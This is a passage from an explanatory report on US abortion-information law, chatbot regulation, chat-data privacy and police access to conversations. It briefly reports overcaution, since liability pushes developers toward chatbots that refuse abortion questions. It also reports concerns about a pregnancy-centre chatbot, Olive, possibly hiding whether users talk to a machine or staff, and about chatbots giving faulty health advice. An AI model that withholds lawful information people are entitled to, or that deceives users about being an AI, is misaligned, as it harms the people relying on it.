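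Some parents will object to any answer about contraception, and some abortion-rights groups will object if the chatbot doesn't list clinics for a 17-year-old. The second objection is strong in states where she can legally consent to an abortion herself, and a chatbot that has her state and age could list clinics for her.

### Whether a state can ban abortion information

Some opponents of abortion want the law to cover information as well as pills and procedures. In 2022 the National Right to Life Committee proposed a model state law that would have treated instructions given by phone or over the internet as aiding an illegal abortion. A South Carolina bill that year had similar provisions, and a 2023 Texas bill would have required internet providers to block websites such as Plan C's. Neither bill became law. In 2025 South Carolina senators considered another bill with limits on abortion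 information, but a subcommittee declined to advance it in November.

The Comstock Act, an older federal law that Congress has not repealed, bans information about how to get an abortion as well as abortion drugs. Congress extended part of it to the internet in 1996, but the Justice Department said at the time that it considered the ban on abortion speech unconstitutional and wouldn't enforce it. A later administration could change that position, but it would face a strong First Amendment challenge.

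The closest precedent is *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975). A Virginia newspaper printed an advertisement for abortion services in New York, where they were legal, and Virginia convicted the editor. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, partly because Virginia couldn't stop its residents from learning about a lawful service in another state. The Court has since overturned *Roe* but not *Bigelow*. A chatbot that lists New Mexico clinics for a Texan is doing something very similar to what the newspaper did.

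Free speech law doesn't protect everything a person says to help with a crime. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law against encouraging illegal immigration by interpreting it to cover only intentionally soliciting or helping with illegal acts. Explaining in general how telehealth abortion works is therefore much safer legally than arranging an illegal delivery for a particular person. It is unclear whose intent would count if a chatbot gave the help, because a model isn't a legal person and its developer doesn't see each conversation beforehand.

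In cases about minors, courts have distinguished speech about abortion from practical help in getting one. A federal appeals court blocked Idaho's ban on "recruiting" minors for abortions, finding that it covered protected speech such as counselling and education, but did not block the state's bans on "harbouring" and "transporting" them. In July 2025 a federal judge ruled that a similar recruiting ban in Tennessee was unconstitutional. These rulings would help a developer whose chatbot told a Tennessee teenager that abortion is legal in Illinois, but would help less if an AI agent booked her a car to get there.

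Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. A developer could still argue that its users have a right to receive information, whatever rights the developer itself has.

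States can also try consumer protection law, which punishes deceptive claims without requiring a ban on speech. In December 2025 South Dakota's attorney general sued Mayday Health, a group that publishes information about abortion pills, over advertisements he called deceptive. States that support abortion rights could use the same approach against a chatbot that sends women to an unproven treatment.

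### Medical and legal advice without a licence

Most new chatbot laws concern emotional dependence and suicide, with little about abortion. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's survey from April, lists several for "companion" chatbots, which simulate a friendship or romance. As of December 2026, some are in force and others are not:

| State | What the law requires or forbids | In effect from |
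|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | Companion chatbots must disclose that they aren't human and block sexual content for minors | January 1, 2026 |
| Tennessee (SB 1580) | AI can't present itself as a licensed mental health professional | July 1, 2026 |
| Oregon (SB 1546) | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI; users can sue for $1,000 per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington (HB 2225) | Companion chatbots must disclose that they aren't human and follow safety rules for minors | January 1, 2027 |

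Laws against sexual content are meant to stop erotic conversations with children, but a cautious developer could also apply them to questions about contraception. The laws would do less harm if they explicitly exempted health education.

Each state's definition of a chatbot determines whether these laws cover an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT or Gemini. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their main products. If they succeed, a companion app could face stricter duties than the general-purpose chatbot that more people ask about abortion.

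Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Ally" would break this rule, but one that calls itself an AI and then gives detailed advice about misoprostol may not. Kentucky has tried to go further. In January 2026 its attorney general brought what Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* calls the first enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider, partly over mental health advice to minors from chatbots with no professional qualification.

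Users have also sued over chatbots' health advice. In *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, Law360 reports that a Florida man alleges inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. A woman could make a similar claim if a chatbot dismissed the symptoms of an ectopic pregnancy. She would have to show that the advice was faulty, that it caused the delay, and that the company is legally responsible.

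Developers' defences include Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it is unsettled whether the law covers text that a chatbot composes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also use their terms of use to shift responsibility to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. The terms may offer less protection against claims by someone who never agreed to them, such as a friend whom a chatbot wrongly assured that she could order abortion pills without legal risk.

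This uncertainty encourages developers to say too little. A woman may be able to sue if a chatbot misinforms her, but she almost certainly can't if it refuses to answer and she misses Florida's six-week limit as a result. A law that protected accurate, sourced information while leaving developers liable for careless advice would reduce that imbalance.

### Chatbots built for one purpose

Some organisations avoid the problems of general-purpose models by building their own chatbots. They decide which questions the chatbot answers and which sources it uses.

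| Chatbot | Operator | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Roo | Planned Parenthood | Teenagers with questions about sex, bodies and relationships |
| Charley | Abortion-rights supporters | People in the US who want an abortion |
| Ally | Women First Digital | People in many countries who want an abortion |
| Olive | Choose Life Marketing, for pregnancy centres | Women who are considering abortion |

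Planned Parenthood launched Roo in 2019 for teenagers who would rather type a question than ask an adult. Its educators wrote the answers, and the software matched each question to one of them. Roo was built to answer many of the questions on which Meta's leaked rules restrict advice. Parents who trust Planned Parenthood may welcome this, and even those who don't can see who runs the chatbot.

Charley also guides users through prepared choices, and asks for a postcode and the date of the last period to show the options that apply. Prepared answers are easier to check and correct. When court orders changed the rules for mifepristone twice in four days in May 2026, the operator of a scripted tool could have edited one page. A developer can't change a single fact in a trained language model as easily, although web search helps. But a scripted tool may have no answer for a woman with an unusual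 medical condition, and it goes out of date once its staff stop maintaining it.

Olive's maker advertises it for "abortion minded women searching for answers" and claims that it "engages like a real person". According to Ensley, of the abortion-rights group Reproaction, a pregnancy centre can switch a conversation between Olive and a staff member, and it is unclear whether users learn which one they are talking to. Ensley expects Olive to mislead women because an anti-abortion company made it, but she quotes none of its answers, so its accuracy remains an open question. The complaint about the lack of clear disclosure is better supported.

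A state would struggle to make Olive mention abortion clinics. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that California probably couldn't force licensed pregnancy centres to post notices about state-funded abortions. The same principle would protect Charley from a law that made it advertise pregnancy centres. A law requiring chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine is easier to defend, because it doesn't make either side promote what it opposes.

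The companies that supply the underlying models can demand more. Anthropic's constitution lets a business limit Claude to certain subjects, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. It also must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services to deceive people or to interfere with their access to critical services. A pregnancy centre that built its chatbot on either company's model could have it decline to name an abortion clinic, but the centre would have a hard time justifying letting a woman believe she was booking an appointment at one.

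## Privacy, and the cost of telling a chatbot where you live

If a woman tells a chatbot which state she lives in, it can tell her the law that applies there. But once she types "I'm seven weeks pregnant and I live in Houston", the company that runs the chatbot holds a record that links a pregnancy to a place and, through her account, to her. If she comes back a week later to ask how much bleeding is normal, the record also suggests how the pregnancy ended.

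Leaving out her location protects her less than she might expect. Kaleva and colleagues, who interviewed 18 Americans about asking chatbots reproductive health questions, point out that many companies collect the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), country and time zone, which can reveal roughly where she is. What she types still matters, though, because an IP address doesn't reveal that she is pregnant.

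### What happens to a chat

A normal ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until she deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It then disappears from her view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already separated it from her account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons.

The legal exception has already affected ordinary users. In May 2025, a court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep chats as evidence. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that the company preserved even deleted and temporary chats. If a woman deleted a conversation about abortion that June, OpenAI still had it, and she could do nothing more to remove it. The duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025.

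Temporary chats offer more privacy. OpenAI doesn't train its models on them, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. In other chats, ChatGPT can save "memories", notes that it uses to personalise later answers. OpenAI treats memory and training as separate settings, so turning off one doesn't turn off the other.

A chatbot's memory can expose a user's health information to people close to them, not only to the police. One interviewee shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. The interviewee found this funny, but a similar disclosure could endanger a woman hiding a pregnancy from a violent partner.

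Company staff and contractors can read some chats. In 2025 Google warned Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and it kept reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deleted them. A company can also contact the police without waiting for a request. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a case unrelated to abortion, in which a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

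Advertising is a newer use of chat data. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Under a policy dated April 30, it shares some user information with outside marketing partners to target ads, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). OpenAI said when it announced the ads that it would not show them near sensitive topics such as health. Meta uses conversations with its AI to target ads in most countries. It has made a similar promise about health, but Kaleva and colleagues question how it will apply it. For example, a request for a cheap hotel near a clinic in Albuquerque could count as health or as travel.

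Police can also demand chats. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, US authorities need a warrant approved by a judge to get the content of a conversation. A subpoena can be enough for other account data, and many subpoenas don't need a judge's approval. If police ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data, it does so for 90 days and can extend this by another 90, so deleting a chat after that request may be too late. OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional.

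In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without a warrant if it believes this is necessary to prevent a person's death or serious injury. An officer in a state that treats a fetus as a person could try to use this exception to stop a planned abortion. OpenAI's policy doesn't address that situation, and the company decides each request individually.

The policy doesn't cover private lawsuits either. A man who sues his girlfriend's friend under HB 7, the Texas law on suppliers of abortion pills, could ask the court to make the friend hand over her own chats.

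### Health in ChatGPT

OpenAI's main health product now separates health conversations from other chats less than it used to. The earlier version stored health chats, files and memories apart from the rest of ChatGPT and excluded them from training, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health*. Its replacement, Health in ChatGPT, lets US users connect medical records and data from their phones and ask about them in any chat.

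OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, still rules out using connected records for training or targeted ads. But depending on a user's settings, OpenAI may train its models on her conversations about those records. *Health in ChatGPT* explains that these conversations can also create memories that influence unrelated chats. If she connects a record that contains a pregnancy test and later disconnects it, OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already written about the test stays in her history until she deletes that too. She can ask about abortion without connecting any records, and they wouldn't improve an answer about state law.

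HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover what someone tells a consumer chatbot. OpenAI sells hospitals and clinicians separate products that support HIPAA compliance. Police could still obtain records from a clinic that uses these products, because HIPAA allows the clinic to hand them over under a court order.

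### What the interviewees feared and did

Kaleva and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They screened 420 people with a questionnaire and chose users of several chatbots, some with high concern about privacy and some with low. Each video interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and two researchers sorted the transcripts into themes.

Twelve interviewees worried more about privacy when the subject was abortion. Nine feared government surveillance of sensitive conversations, and 12 feared that companies would sell their data. One woman in Tennessee thought people in states with bans should assume that such data goes "straight to the authorities". The researchers found no evidence that popular chatbots do this. A woman in Washington had a more plausible worry, that if she asked about abortion out of curiosity and later had a miscarriage, someone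 might use the chat to argue that she had ended the pregnancy.

Six of the nine interviewees in states with bans said they would avoid chatbots for questions about abortion, compared with four of the nine elsewhere. These numbers are too small to establish a difference between the groups. The study also did not include anyone who avoided chatbots altogether out of fear.

The most common precaution was holding back details such as names, ages or symptoms, which fifteen interviewees did. One decided not to ask Copilot about miscarriage at all. Fourteen had deleted chats or said they would, but only three had used their chatbot's privacy and security settings. One interviewee guessed that typing "Delete" might erase a conversation, though she doubted it would work. The most cautious, a 23-year-old in Virginia, asked about period cramps from a separate account, in a private browser window and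 through a VPN, which hides the user's IP address.

Withholding details from a chatbot can make its answers less useful. One interviewee in Indiana gave a location to find nearby abortion clinics for a friend, and another in Ohio described specific symptoms during an abortion at home to find out when bleeding was a concern. Vaguer questions would have protected their privacy better, but a vague answer about the bleeding could have been dangerous.

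### Digital evidence in abortion cases

*Facebook, Google Give Police Data to Prosecute Abortion Seekers* (Tangalakis-Lippert, 2023) reports that US investigators were using messages and searches in abortion cases before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. A Mississippi grand jury indicted Latice Fisher for murder in 2018 after she lost a pregnancy at home. The evidence included searches on her phone for abortion pills. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

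The best-known case began in Nebraska in 2022, when a tip led police to investigate a 17-year-old and her mother. Meta gave police the pair's Facebook messages about abortion pills in response to a warrant, according to Fortune's *Facebook turned over chats used in prosecution of 17-year-old in abortion case* (2022). Prosecutors charged the mother under an older state law against most abortions after 20 weeks. She pleaded guilty and received a two-year prison sentence. Meta said the warrants had not mentioned abortion.

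That detail exposes a weakness in a California law passed the same year. The law bars companies based in the state, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, from giving data to other states' police for investigations into abortions that are legal under California law. But a company may not recognise an abortion investigation if police describe it as something else in the warrant. It is also unclear whether courts would apply the law to chatbots.

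In May 2025 the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched a nationwide network of number-plate cameras for a woman who had self-managed an abortion. The sheriff said he was concerned only for her safety, but 404 Media's *Police Said They Surveilled Woman Who Had an Abortion for Her 'Safety.'* cites court records of a "death investigation" in which police considered charging her. The cameras could track her car even if she had never told a chatbot where she lived.

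Most known investigations begin when someone contacts the authorities. In If/When/How's study of cases from 2000 to 2020, healthcare providers and social workers reported 45% of the adults, and acquaintances reported another 26%. In a more recent Georgia case, described in Jezebel's *Police Charge Woman With Murder for Allegedly Taking Abortion Pill*, hospital staff alerted police after a woman who had taken misoprostol came in with pain.

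Another recent case, in Durham, North Carolina, began with an emergency call. According to Law&Crime's *18-year-old mom-to-be left newborn in toilet after taking abortion drug*, an 18-year-old had given birth to a living boy at 31 weeks, and police alleged that she had ordered mifepristone online. Ertelt (2026) reports in *Charges Dropped Against Woman Who Left Her Premature Baby in the Toilet* that prosecutors had dropped all charges against her and her boyfriend by late October 2026. In *Body of Evidence*, Blythe (2026) describes advocates' concern that fear of arrest will lead women to delay care.

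Investigators do not appear to have used a chatbot log in any publicly known abortion case, though they could have done so in a sealed case. They have used such logs in other cases. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot. KEYT reports that prosecutors in a Florida murder case cite the suspect's alleged questions to ChatGPT about putting a body in a dumpster.

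A Nebraska prosecutor could probably seek a ChatGPT conversation with the same kind of warrant used to get the Facebook messages. The legal privilege that protects a conversation with a lawyer generally doesn't cover one with a chatbot, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege".

Digital records can also help a woman who says someone pressured her to have an abortion. In a Texas lawsuit, the *Amended Complaint* (2026) cites a man's text about online clinics and the dates he ordered and received abortion pills. The woman alleges that he brought the pills to her house and asked her to take them, and that she refused. Opponents of abortion could fairly object that deleting messages quickly would destroy such evidence. A woman in that position should keep her own copies, if she can do so safely.

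### The advice to avoid AI

If/When/How and its partners, I Need an A and Digital Defense Fund, tell people to take abortion questions to expert organisations instead of chatbots, partly because companies may store or share users' data. This is risky for anyone who faces surveillance, prosecution or a violent partner. They recommend using encrypted messaging and private browsers, and regularly deleting searches, texts and call logs when that is safe.

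The case for referring users to a lawyer is strongest when they ask about personal legal risk. If a woman wants to know whether her sister could face charges for ordering abortion pills, a lawyer at the Repro Legal Helpline can ask for the details in confidence. A chatbot needs the same details to answer well, but they end up in a record that police may be able to obtain.

For other questions, the groups' advice assumes that she has a safer source. Many women in states with bans wouldn't know where to look for information, and may learn from a chatbot that these organisations exist. I Need an A and Plan C told Salon that ChatGPT was sending them visitors. The alternatives also leave traces. A call to a hotline may appear on a phone bill that a parent reads, and a visit to an abortion website reveals more in a browser history than a visit to ChatGPT. Medical staff can give better advice about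 bleeding than a chatbot can, but the call to the police in Georgia came from medical staff.

A chatbot can reduce the conflict by naming a confidential service before it asks for anything personal. Users can then call that service if they have a safe way to do so, or continue with the chatbot if they don't.

### Asking for less

Developers and users have several ways to limit what goes into the record:

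| Measure | What it can keep private | What the company may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for the state | City, address and exact position | IP address and the question itself |
| Give conditional answers | State, weeks of pregnancy and who orders the pills | IP address and the question itself |
| Use a temporary chat | Saved history on a shared account or phone | A copy for up to 30 days, in ChatGPT's case |
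| Show a short privacy notice first | Whatever the user then decides not to type | Everything she does type |

Knowing the user's state is enough to answer most questions about US abortion law. Knowing the city helps only with practical matters such as finding the nearest clinic, and a chatbot can instead list the clinics in neighbouring states and let the user work out the distance.

Conditional answers can protect details more sensitive than the user's state. If a chatbot asks "Would you be ordering for yourself?" and a woman in Texas replies "No, my sister is", she has created written evidence against her sister. The chatbot could instead describe the risks to the patient and to a helper without asking which one she is. Similarly, it can give the limit on the length of pregnancy and the point from which it is counted, and let her do the counting. In an emergency, such as a possible haemorrhage,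 the chatbot should ask what it needs to know and tell her to get help.

A temporary chat is most useful against someone who picks up her phone, and it works best if she starts one before she types anything sensitive. Many users won't know this, which is one reason for a short notice. Kaleva and colleagues recommend reminders about privacy settings and gentle discouragement from oversharing, but they didn't test either. For ChatGPT, a notice could read:

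> You only need to tell me your state, not your name or city. This chat stays in your account until you delete it, and police could get it with a warrant. A temporary chat won't appear in your history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

A notice that mentions police could frighten away a woman in New Jersey who has little to fear, so a developer should test the wording before using it widely. The company should also write the notice rather than have the model generate it, because the model may have learned an older version of the company's terms, and should update the notice when those terms change.

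Companies could also keep less data. After *Dobbs*, Google promised to delete visits to abortion clinics from users' location histories, although later tests showed that it didn't always do so. A chatbot company could similarly delete conversations about abortion after a few days, but its software would first have to identify them, which could create the list that users fear. Keeping all chats for less time would avoid this problem, but it would also delete conversations that some people want to keep.
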